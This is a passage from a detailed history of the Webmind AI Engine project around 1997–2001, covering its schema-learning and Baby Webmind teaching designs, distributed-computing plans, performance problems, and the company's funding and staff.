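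Another process searched the database for combinations of links that occurred often and passed them to a component that specialized in higher-order inference, which is reasoning about statements instead of things. While "Birds fly" relates two kinds of thing, "If a bird is very heavy, it does not fly" relates two statements, and so requires links that point to other links. Programs that plan or follow instructions need such statements because they have to work out what will happen if they take a certain action.

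Goertzel recalled that in 1999, when association, concept formation and reasoning were beginning to work together, the team thought that real intelligence was "just around the corner". He gave no measurements of how much better they worked together than separately.

### Evolving schemas

The AI Engine needed schemas to act. The team turned to these late, having neglected action in favour of perception. A schema might move a file, answer a question or decide what the system should think about next. People could write some schemas in KNOW, but the system was supposed to learn most of them.

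The method combined inference with genetic programming. An ordinary genetic programming system starts with a population of random programs and runs each one to see how well it does a task. It then makes new programs from the best ones by exchanging parts between two programs (crossover) and making random changes (mutation). After many generations, the programs may do the task well.

In his overview of the design, Goertzel described how the AI Engine was to go about it:

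1. It looks for a goal that is important but poorly satisfied in some important context. A context is a group of perceptions and actions that belong together, which the system identifies from a complete record of its past.
2. It uses inference to estimate how well each existing schema would achieve the goal in that context.
3. It makes new schemas at random, but from components that have been useful for similar goals in similar contexts.
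4. It selects pairs of promising schemas, then crosses and mutates them.
5. It runs the schemas it expects to work, and gives credit to those that turn out to be useful.

Suppose the goal is to put all of last week's price reports in one directory. The system may have one schema that finds files by date and deletes them, and another that finds files by name and moves them. Crossing the two could produce a schema that finds files by date and moves them, which is close to what the system needs, but it could equally produce one that finds files by name and deletes them.

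A standard genetic programming system would have to run the second schema to discover that it was bad, while the AI Engine might infer from its stored knowledge about deletion that the reports would be lost. But such inferences would have been least reliable at the start, when the system had little knowledge to draw on.

Goertzel called schema learning one of the most critical parts of the design and one of the most computationally intractable. It was intractable mainly because there are so many possible programs. With 40 basic operations, there are about 100 million sequences of five and more than ten quadrillion sequences of ten, before allowing for conditions and repetition. An evolutionary search covers only a small fraction of them, but the AI Engine had to evaluate each candidate with a series of inferences, then do the same for other goals and contexts. Some kinds of language learning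 needed the next most computation. None of this work had to happen in real time, so the company hoped to spread it over volunteers' computers through Webworld.

Much depended on schema learning. Goertzel considered the AI Engine itself one very large schema, so a program good enough at improving schemas could eventually improve itself. He thought the difficulty of improving small schemas indicated how hard self-improvement would be. The team had what he called "some practical experience" of schema learning but had not tested it extensively, and his overview gave no example of a schema the system had learned.

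### Where learning language from text fell short

Goertzel called language the "biggest thorn in our side". The team first tried to have the AI Engine learn language by finding patterns in texts, as the psynet model would suggest. This "didn't work very well", and the company brought in the linguists' databases of rules.

The team settled on a grammar that gives each word a bundle of features, such as its part of speech, whether it is singular or plural, and what it can combine with. Two words can combine only if their features are compatible. "Birds" can combine with "fly" because both are plural, but "bird" cannot. The team stored these bundles as nodes that the system's other processes could also work on, so in principle the AI Engine could revise its grammar in the same way as its beliefs.

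A program that speaks has to find the right grammar and also turn the information it contains into sentences. In Sherwood's profile, Verspoor gave the example of a system that contains the information that a cat is similar to a lion, but still has to express it within the rules of English.

Using the databases compromised Goertzel's theory that the structures of a mind should emerge from actors interacting with one another, because linguists had supplied one of the most complicated structures ready-made. The question was still open in June 2000, when Intelligenesis (2000) advertised for a linguist and listed among its "deep issues" how much linguistic structure to build in and how much to let the system learn. Goertzel remembered arguing late into the night with a colleague, Stephan Vladimir Bugaj, about how to import such knowledge without obstructing the system's ability to learn.

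Later systems did learn language from raw text. Developers train large language models, which are very large neural networks, to predict the next word, or part of a word, across trillions of words, without writing the grammar by hand. Text therefore contained enough to learn from, and Webmind's poor results were due to its methods and the scale on which it could apply them.

The company instead concluded at the time that a program cannot learn language properly from text alone, because words have to refer to something in its own experience. For example, if the AI Engine had learned from market data what a "big" change was, it could reason by analogy about a big upheaval in a government. So it needed a world to experience and somebody to talk to about it.

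### Baby Webmind

By 2000 the staff had accepted that the finished program would start out as an untaught infant, Baby Webmind. Goertzel called their plan for teaching it "experiential interactive learning", meaning it would learn by acting in a world it shared with its teachers.

The interface, as Goertzel described it, had four parts:

- a chat window for conversation;
- buttons for reward and punishment, which ideally would let the teacher vary the amount;
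- a way for teachers to enter their own emotions on several scales;
- a display of the program's emotions, which were the importance values of some of the nodes that stood for feelings.

He admitted that this was a cruder way to exchange feelings than facial expressions, but thought people managed with about as little in e-mail.

Baby Webmind's world was a database of files. The program could perceive files, directories and web addresses, and perform several dozen basic operations on them. It could also look at series of financial data together with its teachers. The program was meant to understand human life by analogy with this world. It would relate "moving to a new house" to moving a file between directories, and eating to reading a text and breaking it into parts.

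The program's main goal was to be happy, and a single node represented its happiness. Three things raised it:

1. The people interacting with it were happy.
2. It discovered something interesting.
3. Somebody clicked the reward button.

This definition had obvious dangers in a program meant to become far more intelligent than its teachers, but it was only for the early stages. Goertzel noted that what makes people happy changes as they grow up, and he expected the staff to alter the definition by hand as the program matured. He thought this could become automatic once many people and many Webminds were teaching new ones, but that the first time would take continual experiment.

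A lesson might have gone as follows. The teacher types a request to put two price files in a new directory. The program runs the schema that seems most likely to please the teacher. If the files end up in the right place, the teacher clicks the reward button and records a good mood, so the program's happiness rises and the schema gets credit. If not, the poorly satisfied goal becomes a target for schema learning. The words "put", "two" and "new" have also occurred alongside particular changes in the directory, so the program can begin to link each word to what it refers to.

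The aim was a program that could talk spontaneously about what it was doing and would seem intelligent and self-aware to most intelligent people, including computer scientists. Goertzel insisted that this was not the Turing test, but people would still have judged the program by its conversation, which is closer to Turing's standard than to Goertzel's own definition of intelligence.

Critics objected that the internet would not be a rich enough world for such a mind. Goertzel called the objection "plain old anthropomorphism". He replied that the internet contained an enormous amount of data, and that relating numbers to text could do for the program what relating sight to sound does for the human brain. But he conceded that the program might need eyes and ears.

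His reply addresses the amount of data better than the kind. Baby Webmind could read a great deal about the human world but could act only on files, which behave very differently from houses and food. A file can be in two places at once, for example, and it cannot fall. The program would have had to rely entirely on what people told it to learn that birds can fall. The psynet model also called for a community of similar minds, but the first Baby Webmind would have had only human teachers.

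The design was never tested, because the lessons never properly began. The team had built a way for the program and its teachers to interact, but version 0.5 was far too slow for serious teaching. Goertzel also acknowledged that the link between language and experience in the file world was still a conjecture, since "we haven't actually gotten this aspect of the system working yet". He hoped to have it working within months, and expected Baby Webmind to hold its first moderately intelligent conversations in 2002.

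## Running the mind on many computers

Goertzel planned to run each AI Engine on a cluster of powerful machines and send its slowest work to home PCs, eventually millions of them. This plan determined the company's choice of hardware and programming language, and helps explain why version 0.5 was so slow.

### From supercomputers to ordinary PCs

At first Goertzel thought he would need a new kind of machine. According to Goertzel and Goertzel's manuscript, he hoped for a biological computer that would grow its own memory and processors as it thought. He found that the technology was at least two decades away.

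He turned to supercomputers. While teaching mathematics at the University of Nevada he used a Cray Y-MP, which the university had obtained as part of the federal government's compensation to the state for accepting nuclear waste. The Cray was fast and easy to use, but it was built to do the same operation on many numbers at once. That suits mathematics better than a mind, in which one actor may be reasoning while another reads a text. (The manuscript gives the Cray thousands of processors. The Y-MP had at most eight, but each of them was fastest when it applied one instruction to a long row of numbers, so the objection still has some force.)

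Later, in Australia, he had access to a Connection Machine, whose processors could each do something different. This design was closer to the brain and to his theory, but the machine was awkward to program and not much faster than a network of good PCs. Its maker, Thinking Machines, went bankrupt, then tried to survive by selling software that made a network of ordinary workstations behave like a Connection Machine.

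Goertzel concluded that the best hardware would be whatever the mass market paid engineers to improve. In his example, a team sets out in 1995 to build a supercomputer from 100,000 of the best chips available and takes three years to finish. If chips double in speed every 18 months, new ones are four times as fast by 1998, so the machine is only as powerful as 25,000 of them. By 2001 it is only as powerful as about 6,250 new chips. The owner of a network can keep up by replacing one computer at a time.

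His reasoning was sound for the 1990s. Later, the computer games market funded the development of graphics chips that do the same calculation on many numbers at once, and these became the standard hardware for neural networks. They resemble the kind of machine he had rejected because he thought it suited mathematics but not building a mind.

He also thought a network was a better model of the mind than a single computer. An ordinary computer does one thing at a time, while the processors in a network work independently and exchange messages, as groups of brain cells do. The first chapter of *Wild Computing* (Goertzel, 1999) is titled "The Network is the Computer is the Mind", which extends an advertising slogan of the computer maker Sun Microsystems.

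The failure of Goertzel's 1994 Haskell program gave him another reason to want a network, because he could not tell whether the idea was wrong or the program was too small. According to *OpenCog Hyperon* (2023), an introduction to a later system, written by Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues, the size of the human brain made him suspect that scale was essential. The internet seemed to offer that scale. His suspicion was reasonable but hard to refute, because anyone can blame a disappointing result on too little hardware.

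### Why Java

A program written for Windows does not normally run on a Macintosh or a Unix machine. A Java program runs on the Java Virtual Machine, a separate program that translates its requests for each operating system. The same actor could therefore run on any computer with a Java Virtual Machine, though Goertzel acknowledged some technical differences. This was important because Webmind was supposed to spread to strangers' computers.

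Java had three other attractions:

- It made communication between machines relatively simple. A node in one computer's memory could have a link to a node in another's, and the programmer did not have to treat that link differently.
- It freed the memory of discarded objects automatically. The AI Engine constantly created and deleted nodes and links. In C++, the main alternative, programmers had to release the memory themselves, and mistakes caused many bugs.
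- It could switch a processor rapidly between tasks, so that many actors seemed to run at once.

The switching worked less well than Goertzel wanted. He and his father called it "exceedingly difficult, though not impossible" to write a Java program in which hundreds of millions of objects all constantly needed to act.

Java was also slower than C++, which ran about 2.5 times as fast in the company's own tests. Goertzel expected the gap to narrow with a special Java chip and better compilers, which translate programs into instructions for the processor.

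### One mind, several machines

The company called the part of a mind that ran on one machine a "lobe". Each lobe divided its nodes into groups, and each group ran on a single processor. A managing process passed messages between lobes and could move a node to another machine if that was more efficient.

A link to another machine worked like any other link, only more slowly, and this delay limited how far a single mind could spread. The figures below are rough assumptions for hardware of the period. The last column shows how long 1,000 steps would take if each had to wait for the one before it.

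| Where the next node is | Delay per step | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| In the same machine's memory | 0.0001 milliseconds | 0.1 milliseconds |
| On another machine in a fast local network | 1 millisecond | 1 second |
| On a home PC connected by modem | 200 milliseconds | 3 minutes 20 seconds |

The delay matters less for independent processes, because they can wait at the same time. But a conversation would be impossible if every thousand steps of thought took three minutes.

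Goertzel treated a fast local network as one mind and the internet as a society of minds. Separate AI Engines could exchange questions and answers and send actors to one another, but they could not share a train of thought. He expected that faster connections would eventually let a single mind extend across the world.

### A plan for the whole internet

In his overview of the design, Goertzel set out how the internet might be organized within about five years. His plan had three layers of computers:

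- **AI servers.** Each cluster of these would hold one mind. Some clusters would run the AI Engine and others would run different AI systems, and they would all communicate in a common language.
- **Commercial servers.** These computers ran online shops, managed warehouse stock and did other heavy work for businesses. They would rent intelligence from an AI cluster over the network, although a company as large as Yahoo might have a cluster of its own.
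- **Client computers.** These were the machines that people used at home and at work. Some would only display results. Others would run Webworld, which would adapt services to the owner and also do background work for the AI servers.

Suppose a customer asks an online shop to suggest a present for a child who likes volcanoes. The shop's server sends the question to an AI cluster, which has to answer within seconds. That night, the cluster sends thousands of home PCs a slower task, such as finding a better procedure for choosing presents.

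Little of this existed when the company closed, and the network of rented minds was still only a diagram. The AI Engine ran across several machines, but it was too slow and needed too many of them to work inside most products. According to Webmind's closing notice, the company's commercial software used the engine only indirectly, through rules it had exported.

### Webworld and the volunteers' computers

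The obvious precedent for Webworld was SETI@home, a program that searched radio telescope data for signs of extraterrestrial intelligence. It ran on volunteers' computers, in the background or as a screen saver, using idle processor time. According to Delaney's *The Power of P2P* (2001), its founders launched it from a laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, on 13 May 1999.

SETI@home grew quickly. According to the essay *Artificial Intelligence in the World Wide Web*, it had reached three million computers and done work equivalent to 60,000 years on a single PC. Volunteers had donated all of this computing, which averaged only about a week per computer. The project's director, David Anderson, hoped to reach 100 million members and to take on environmental and other research, according to *The People's Supercomputer* (2000). The company had good reason to think that people would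 lend their computers to an interesting project.

Webworld was meant to do something more complicated than SETI@home. A computer running SETI@home received a piece of data, analysed it with a fixed program and sent back the result, without needing to communicate with the other volunteers' machines. Napster, which Goertzel also mentioned, let people copy music files from one another's computers but did not distribute any computation.

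A Webworld lobe was a smaller version of an AI Engine lobe, able to run on a single processor with modest memory and perhaps a slow connection. It would host active programs called actors, and exchange actors and messages with other Webworld lobes and with AI Engines, so programs as well as data would move between volunteers' computers. *Webworld* (Goertzel and Bugaj, 2002) introduced the idea through artificial life, the creation of programs that move around and interact independently but cannot reason in complex ways or communicate effectively in language.

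Sending active programs to strangers' computers raises questions of security and control. Goertzel's early designs included strong encryption, he and his colleagues recount. He also wanted control of any large AI to be decentralized, so that no organization with narrow aims could take it over.

How much of a mind could run in this way was a matter of dispute. In May 2001 Yudkowsky argued on a mailing list that nobody yet knew whether human-level AI could run on something like the internet. Goertzel replied that he was nearly certain about the answer, which was that some mental processes suited the internet very well and others did not suit it at all. He divided them roughly as follows:

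| Task | Suitable hardware | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, perception, action and other work in real time | A supercomputer or a fast cluster | The result has to be ready at once |
| Some kinds of logical reasoning | A supercomputer or a fast cluster | Each step depends on the one before |
| Schema learning | Remote computers with fast, permanent connections | Each machine can breed its own candidates, but has to consult a central server to judge them |
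| Tuning the engine's settings | Remote computers, even on modems | A machine can search records of the engine's past performance by itself |

Schema learning was the main reason for having Webworld, but the design he described had a bottleneck at the central server. Remote computers would create the candidate programs, and the server would evaluate them using its database and reasoning rules. If the server could evaluate 1,000 candidates a second and each PC submitted one a second, a thousand PCs would keep the server busy, and a million would find schemas no faster. Evaluation was also the part of schema learning that took the most computation.

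Schema learning also needed a fast connection. Goertzel had proposed in his overview to run it on millions of PCs, but most home users in 2001 still connected by modem. Under his own division of the tasks, their computers could help only with simpler jobs such as tuning.

The company never found out how serious these problems were. Goertzel wrote in the same message that Webworld "was crudely prototyped but never really developed".

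### An intelligent internet within ten years

Goertzel expected the plan to change the internet. He used Turchin's term "metasystem transition" for the point at which a whole comes to dominate its parts. Single-celled creatures in a puddle are best understood one at a time, while a cell in an animal can be understood only as part of the animal. Goertzel thought a mind formed in a similar way when its modules began to work as one.

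He believed the internet would go through the same change. In 2001, the best way to explain events online was to describe particular websites, viruses or shopping programs. In the future, AI systems acting for people, companies and governments would interact so intensively that nobody could understand one part without considering the whole. Buyers and sellers would negotiate directly, and the only intermediaries would be those that dealt in information. He called the result a "global web mind" and wrote of its arrival that "we're betting no more than ten years". After that, he expected it to merge with the people who used it to form the global brain that Turchin had described.

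In an undated essay, Goertzel compared the internet to a very young child and gave it "the next couple decades" to mature. Neither this figure nor his ten-year forecast came from a calculation. The ten years ended in 2011 without a global web mind, although people may disagree about that because his criterion depended on the best way to explain what happens on a network. The forecast also depended on clusters of AI servers that no one had yet built.

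### Building the engine, and building it again

Goertzel announced the first version of the AI Engine before he had written much of it. *webmind is terrible thing to waste* (2008), a sceptical blog post, quotes the announcement, in which he promised a public prototype on his website in mid-1997. He began programming the Java version only in April 1997.

In his account of the company, Goertzel wrote that this early version had substantial success in finding correlations between trends in the news and movements in financial markets. But the experiments also showed that getting the system to work well across several machines would be a large and tedious job in itself, and that a really intelligent system would need billions of actors rather than a small collection.

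The first problem concerned the framework that carried messages and shared out processor time, but in 1999 the team turned its attention to the specialized actors. It organized them into modules for reasoning, language, evolutionary learning, and what it called the "psyche", which covered feelings, goals and motivation. The design needed these abilities, but they made the actors more complicated, and the actors began to overload the code beneath them.

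After a difficult debate, the company decided to rewrite the core from scratch. Goertzel gave the job to the Brazilian team under Cassio Pennachin, a choice he described as very difficult politically within the company. The rewrite cost a good deal of money and lasted from autumn 1999 into early 2000, the period in which the company had promised to finish version 1.0. Goertzel described the new engine as similar to the old one but better engineered.

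The rewrite was probably still worth doing. When the team later needed a much faster engine, it judged the Brazilian design good enough to modify without another complete rebuild.

During 2000 the team added the schema framework and a way for Baby Webmind to learn from experience. It then stopped inventing new kinds of actor and began to reduce their number. By the end of the year it had written nearly all the code the design required, and Goertzel thought the engineering was basically finished.

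### Why version 0.5 was so slow

Version 0.5 was an achievement for a team of at most 50 scientists and engineers working on the AI Engine. All the modules ran together on a network with billions of links, and the program had more than 750,000 lines of Java. Much of this code handled supporting tasks, such as communicating with other programs, balancing the work between machines and reading settings from files.

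But the system was hundreds of times too slow to teach, and it used far too much memory. It needed 8 GB for English words. A program on a 32-bit computer, the usual kind of PC at the time, can address only 4 GB, so the words alone would have required at least two programs working together.

The two billion links in a network of this size would take 40 GB of memory, even if each stored only five 4-byte numbers: two for the nodes it joins, two for its truth value and one for its importance. The nodes and the extra memory that Java uses for every object would add to that.

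Java alone does not explain why the system was so slow. If C++ was 2.5 times as fast, a system that was 250 times too slow in Java would still have been 100 times too slow in C++. The difference may have been larger for a program with so many small objects, but most of the problem must have come from the design.

One reason, according to Goertzel's overview, was that the team had written the system for "extreme generality" so that they could try out many kinds of AI process. A node had to be able to do almost anything, and this flexibility added overhead even when the node had only a simple calculation to do.

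Goertzel and colleagues describe another reason, the order of the work. To update the activation, importance and logical links of a million nodes, Webmind would go from actor to actor, and each actor would carry out its own functions. Its successor, Novamente, would instead take one process at a time and apply it to the nodes and links.

The two methods may do the same calculations, but an ordinary processor is usually faster with the second. It can repeat a short series of instructions on data stored close together, instead of switching between different kinds of task. On a Connection Machine, where each actor could have had its own processor, Webmind's method would have been the natural one.

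Goertzel had therefore chosen PCs for good economic reasons, but kept an organization that suited the hardware he had rejected. He was aware of the general danger, having written with his father that a Webmind built for different hardware would differ in almost every detail. Yet the AI Engine closely followed the psynet model, in which a mind is made of independent actors, and the problem became clear only when there were millions of them.

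### Why a slow system could not be tuned

The team could find good values for the engine's hundreds of settings only by running the system and observing what happened.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the speed mattered. If a useful test takes 10 minutes on a system fast enough to teach, it takes 50 hours on version 0.5, which is 300 times slower.

The simplest way to tune the 300 settings is to try five values of each while leaving the others alone, which takes 1,500 tests. But the settings affect one another, so changing one may change the best value of another. Testing every pair of settings even once takes far longer, because there are 300 × 299 ÷ 2 = 44,850 pairs.

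| System | One test | Settings one at a time | One test of each pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast enough to teach | 10 minutes | 10 days | 10 months |
| Version 0.5 | 50 hours | 8.6 years | 256 years |
| Version 0.5 made 1,000 times faster | 3 minutes | 3 days | 3 months |

Trying every combination of just two values per setting would take 2<sup>300</sup> tests, a number with 91 digits. No speed-up could make that practical, so the team would always have had to rely on judgement and short cuts.

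One shortcut was to tune each module separately. If the 300 settings belong to ten modules of 30 each, only 4,350 of the pairs lie within a module. This removes nine-tenths of the work, but it leaves out the interactions between modules, which Goertzel expected to produce general intelligence.

Another option was to have computers choose the settings. Goertzel planned to have remote machines search the engine's records for better settings, but the engine first had to produce those records. He wrote that it ran so slowly that the testing for automatic tuning took unacceptably long.

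The team was also still finding bugs. When the system gave a poor result, a programmer could not easily tell whether the cause was a bad setting or a mistake in the code, so the team debugged and tuned at the same time. Fixing a bug could then change which settings worked best.

### Five thousand lines of C

To solve the problem, one of the Brazilian engineers, after discussions with Goertzel and others, rewrote the most critical parts of the engine's thinking in about 5,000 lines of C, which usually produces faster programs than Java. The team called these parts the "cognitive core". They kept most of the 750,000 lines of old Java code for communication and other supporting work.

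Goertzel wrote that experiments suggested an improvement of "several orders of magnitude", and the team claimed speed-ups of 1,000 to 10,000 times. If the change of language made the system 2.5 times faster, the remaining factor of at least 400 had to come from a simpler design. That is possible, because the team now knew which processes it wanted and could drop the general machinery that had supported its experiments. The new core organized the work in a less mind-like but more efficient way.

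Even so, making the core 1,000 times faster speeds up the whole system by less than that. Suppose the old core took 99% of the running time and the supporting Java code took the other 1%. The whole system would then run only about 91 times faster, because the Java code would still take as long as before. Even an infinitely fast core could make the whole system at most 100 times faster, which would not be enough for a system hundreds of times too slow.

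Whether this limit applied depends on how the running time was divided, which Goertzel did not report. He also gave no details of the experiments behind the claim. The C core existed, and he found it easier to tune and experiment with. But he said only that it might become usable in products over the next few months, and he gave no results from a complete AI Engine running on it.

### How close was it to completion?

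Goertzel's forecast of 9 to 24 months depended on new funding. Another estimate was $2 million and one to two years. He compared the project to a rocket that needed only its nosecone, and imagined its engineers protesting that it was almost done while the people paying for it objected that it didn't fly.

The time could have been realistic if the engine really was three-quarters finished. Four years had passed since he began the Java version, so at the same rate the last quarter would have taken another 16 months. The money looks less realistic. The company had spent about $20 million, so at the same rate the last quarter would have cost nearly $7 million, although some of the $20 million had gone to products and sales instead of the AI Engine.

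The bigger weakness was assuming that the last quarter would resemble the first three. The team had mostly been designing and writing software, which it knew how to do. It still had to make the system fast enough, find settings that worked, and teach the system. A delay in making it fast enough would hold up the other two tasks, and nobody had yet shown that a fully tuned engine could learn as Baby Webmind was supposed to.

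A passage in Goertzel's overview, evidently added about two months after the company closed, describes a "furious rearchitecture" of the cognitive core. He had not then decided whether the team would adapt the existing program or write a new one.

The hardware was uncertain too. Goertzel thought that a few dozen powerful PCs could do most of the engine's work, but not schema learning or real-time conversation. Schema learning was to run on Webworld, which existed only as a crude prototype. For conversation, the ability he most wanted to demonstrate, he suggested putting a single supercomputer at the centre of the cluster, although he had given up that kind of machine years earlier.

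The funding did not arrive, so nobody could test the forecast under the conditions it assumed. Former staff later built Novamente with a different organization and never completed the AI Engine as planned. In 2001, Goertzel had called the available hardware "barely adequate" for a complete AI system. By 2023 he had changed his mind, and Goertzel and colleagues report that he came to judge the technology of the time inadequate for building practical AGI out of decentralized agents.

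## Raising the money and hiring the staff

Goertzel began programming the AI Engine before the company could pay anyone. According to his résumé, he also taught computer science at the College of Staten Island in 1997 and 1998. He and Pazer had planned to work with a third partner, John Pritchard, who had business contacts and thought they could start a company quickly. The three did not work well together, and Pritchard left to write his own software.

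Goertzel and Pazer then approached venture capital firms, but none invested. Goertzel concluded that he and Pazer had lacked "a good enough story". In early 1998 Pazer's family put in enough money to run the company for about three months. Nobody expected to finish a thinking machine by then, so the founders planned to earn money by using parts of it to predict financial markets.

### The six co-founders

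By the time the family's money arrived, Goertzel and Pazer had four partners:

- **Ken Silverman** was by now doing most of the programming.
- **Jeff Pressing**, a psychology professor in Melbourne with a doctorate in physics, traded on the Australian markets in his spare time. He contributed methods for analysing numerical data, and his role grew after the funding came in.
- **Paul Baclace**, an experienced software developer in California, had written to Goertzel asking to join.
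- **Onar Aam**, a philosopher, composer and programmer in Norway, had known Goertzel online for years.

Pazer was the first chief executive and the only one of the six with real business experience. Pressing, Baclace and Aam all lived far from New York, so the company was international before it could afford an office abroad.

### A newspaper column, a loan and a firm in Chicago

A friend introduced Goertzel to Thomas Petzinger, a *Wall Street Journal* columnist. Petzinger's article about the company appeared on the front page of the paper's second section, probably in the spring or early summer of 1998, when the family's money was running out. The article attracted no venture capital, but wealthy readers invested enough to keep the company running for roughly another six months.

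Newspaper publicity had already brought offers of money to other scientists who wanted to forecast markets. Times Higher Education's *First year's salary* describes the founders of the Prediction Company, a group of physicists in Santa Fe, wondering in February 1992 how to attract $100 million. The *New York Times* then put an article about them on its front page, and more than 100 rich people telephoned to offer money. Private investors like these could decide based on an article, while a venture capital firm usually spends months examining a company before investing.

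The *New York Times* later wrote about Intelligenesis too, but by the autumn of 1998 the company was again close to bankruptcy. The market-prediction software was selling more slowly than the founders had expected, and the AI Engine was proving harder to build. Share prices had fallen, and according to Goertzel almost nobody in New York closed a venture capital deal that autumn. The friend who had introduced him to Petzinger saved the company with a substantial loan at the last minute. More than once in this period, money reached the company's account only a couple of hours before salaries were due. The employees did not realize how close the company was to failing.

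The loan lasted until early 1999, when the company closed its first venture capital deal. The investor was a small Chicago firm where a friend of Pazer's brother-in-law was a partner. The firm's partners wanted to invest more than the founders were asking for, so that the company would have a reserve. The founders tried to persuade them to invest less, because they expected sales to pick up soon and thought they could easily raise more later. Taking less money usually lets founders keep a larger share of their company, but it was risky for people who had just needed an emergency loan to pay their staff.

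Investors were optimistic too. Perdue (1999), in *Interactive Minds Closing Second Venture Catalyst Fund*, reported that American venture capitalists had invested a record $3.59 billion in the first quarter of 1999, nearly a third more than a year earlier. Internet companies received $2.1 billion of it. But a fairly small number of investors were pursuing ever larger deals, which made it harder for a new company to raise a modest sum, so personal connections were especially useful to a company like Intelligenesis.

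### Andy Siciliano and his associates

While the founders were negotiating with the Chicago firm, Pazer found them a much richer backer. Andy Siciliano had started as a trader in Chicago in 1983 and by 1998 was head of fixed income and treasuries at Swiss Bank Corporation, according to Intelligenesis.

When the company announced his appointment, it did not explain why such a senior banker was available. According to Goertzel, Siciliano had been running the foreign exchange group at UBS, the bank formed when Swiss Bank merged with Union Bank of Switzerland. Before the merger, the group had invested heavily in Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that lost billions of dollars in 1998. The group lost many hundreds of millions, and UBS, worried about its public image, encouraged Siciliano to retire. He had been retired for about six months and was bored when Goertzel met him.

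Siciliano had more reason than most bankers to take academic theories about markets seriously. He had spent his early career at O'Connor and Associates, a firm that grew rich trading options with the help of the Black-Scholes pricing formula. Academics knew the formula well, but Goertzel wrote that traders had not used it before O'Connor did. Siciliano had also arranged an exclusive agreement between Swiss Bank and the Prediction Company.

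Goertzel and Pazer first suggested that he start a hedge fund based on their market predictions. He was more interested in the internet, where new entrepreneurs were becoming richer than the bankers of the 1980s. He offered instead to become chief executive and invest a substantial amount of his own money. When he took over in April 1999, Pazer became president, and Goertzel was chairman and chief technology officer.

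From then on, much of the money came from Siciliano and his friends and associates, including an Asian financier whom Goertzel did not name. The founders knew this money would eventually run out. In the summer of 2000 they thought they had found a new backer, an overseas media company, but that deal later collapsed.

### What the investors thought they were buying

One partner in the Chicago firm looked for other investors by telling people, "This is the best cocktail party investment you'll ever see." If the company built a thinking machine and predicted the markets, he said, they would become extremely rich and could say they had been there from the start. If it failed, they could say they had taken part in an interesting swindle.

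The pitch was a joke, but it contained a real argument about risk. If a $20,000 investment will return either 100 times as much or nothing, the investor breaks even on average when the chance of success is 1%, and loses 90% on average when it is 0.1%. A careful investor would want to know which figure was closer to the truth, but hardly anyone could judge that for a kind of program nobody had built before. The partner avoided the problem by offering people who could afford to lose the money a good story even if the investment failed.

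Some investors had thought about the science. Frank Mosca, a psychologist who helped lead the group that invested after Petzinger's column, had his own theory of the mind and sympathized with Goertzel's. Terry Marks, another psychologist and friend, invested a significant sum. But Goertzel acknowledged that most investors had simply seen very clever people doing something exciting during a boom. When asked whether the software would work, one of them said that depended on what "work" meant, but that it would surely do something interesting.

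Goertzel compared these investors to record company executives of the late 1960s, who did not understand rock music but signed strange bands because young people were buying their records. He considered the investors' faith in him largely justified, since he believed his team had a better design for a mind. He also thought companies with no original technology had raised money in the same way, which means that investors' enthusiasm was not evidence that the design was good.

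Investors like these gave the researchers a lot of freedom. They had bought a share in "something interesting" and were unlikely to insist on a particular result by a particular date. But because they could not assess the AI Engine, they also had no good way to tell whether the project was failing or just late.

### The main hires

Goertzel used the money to hire specialists for the parts of the mind his theory had left open. The first, Wang, brought a working logic.

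Verspoor, who directed the work on language, had studied computer science and cognitive science at Rice University and earned a doctorate in cognitive science at Edinburgh. She had then spent a year at a Microsoft research institute in Sydney. Sherwood reported that she worked there on turning a representation of meaning into sentences.

Anton Kolonin had been working in Novosibirsk, Siberia, on his own project, also called "Webmind", which was meant to make the global brain visible. Some of its main ideas gradually entered the AI Engine's design. He later had a large part in working out how the system could learn schemas, and Goertzel thought Kolonin understood this better than anyone.

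Stephan Vladimir Bugaj had become a researcher at Bell Labs without a bachelor's degree, and came to the company from an internet advertising agency. He worked on AI theory, product design and the computer network, and met with prospective customers. He also argued with the building's managers about how many servers the floor could bear. Bugaj called himself and Goertzel "Uberjanitors" because they also ordered supplies and repaired the network.

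The most important hire was probably Cassio Pennachin, a 21-year-old university student in Belo Horizonte, Brazil. He answered an online advertisement in late summer 1998 and offered to work for a month without pay to prove himself. Goertzel asked him to repair some code for evolving new actors. Pennachin and the Brazilian programmers who followed him became known for politely asking to make a few changes to an American colleague's program, then returning a faster, better-designed version a few days later. Goertzel joked that these versions kept exactly three of the original lines. Pennachin also proved to be a good manager, so the company let him hire assistants, and the Brazilian group grew into its largest office.

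Some of the recruits were not established specialists. Cate Hartley, a recent cognitive science graduate from Stanford, became prominent because she had a natural feel for how to teach Baby Webmind. Goertzel thought that knowledgeable people with doctorates were easy to find and often lacked imagination. He preferred people who had taught themselves a subject and worked for years on their own project. The drawback was that several had their own theories of how to build a mind. One programmer, Youlian Troyanov, switched every few months between thinking AI was easy and thinking it was impossible.

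### Shane Legg

Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind about a decade later, also worked for Webmind. He was a senior software engineer there from September 1999 to May 2001, according to Stackforce's career profile *Shane Legg*. He had previously been an analyst programmer at a company in Auckland, New Zealand.

By these dates, Legg arrived about when the company began to rewrite the core of the AI Engine and stayed until the end, so he was neither a founder nor one of the early specialists whose ideas shaped the design. The profile dates his departure to a month after the company closed. This may be a small mistake, but it may also be correct, because other staff kept working without pay after the closure.

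### Hiring anywhere in the world

Goertzel decided early on that a global team should build the seed of the global brain. He recruited the best people he could find wherever they lived, and joked that he would have hired from other planets if they had been online.

He also hired abroad because New York had plenty of people who knew finance and the media but few who specialized in advanced computer science, and he was sure he found much better talent in other countries. Salaries in Brazil were probably lower too, although he did not mention this as a reason.

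Teams formed in Brazil, and in New Zealand and Australia, where Goertzel had contacts from his academic career. In *How the Brain Does It*, he recalled choosing a job at Waikato University in New Zealand partly because a few of its staff were doing excellent research on machine learning. The company later hired two people from Waikato who knew a great deal about sorting documents automatically. Other employees worked in South Africa, Romania, Siberia, Georgia (the country) and Arizona, many of them alone. Some foreign recruits moved to New York on H-1B visas, which allow American companies to employ skilled foreigners.

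Goertzel regretted scattering people so widely, though he did not regret hiring abroad. He wrote that if he could start again, he would employ fewer isolated people and build small teams, each in one place.

The nature of the project supports his view. A programmer working alone can write a self-contained product from anywhere, but the AI Engine's modules all had to work on the same nodes and links, so a change to one module could easily disrupt another. Novosibirsk was eleven hours ahead of New York, so a question sent from there in the morning reached New York at night. Belo Horizonte was only one to three hours ahead, depending on the season, and its programmers could also ask one another.

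### How many people worked there

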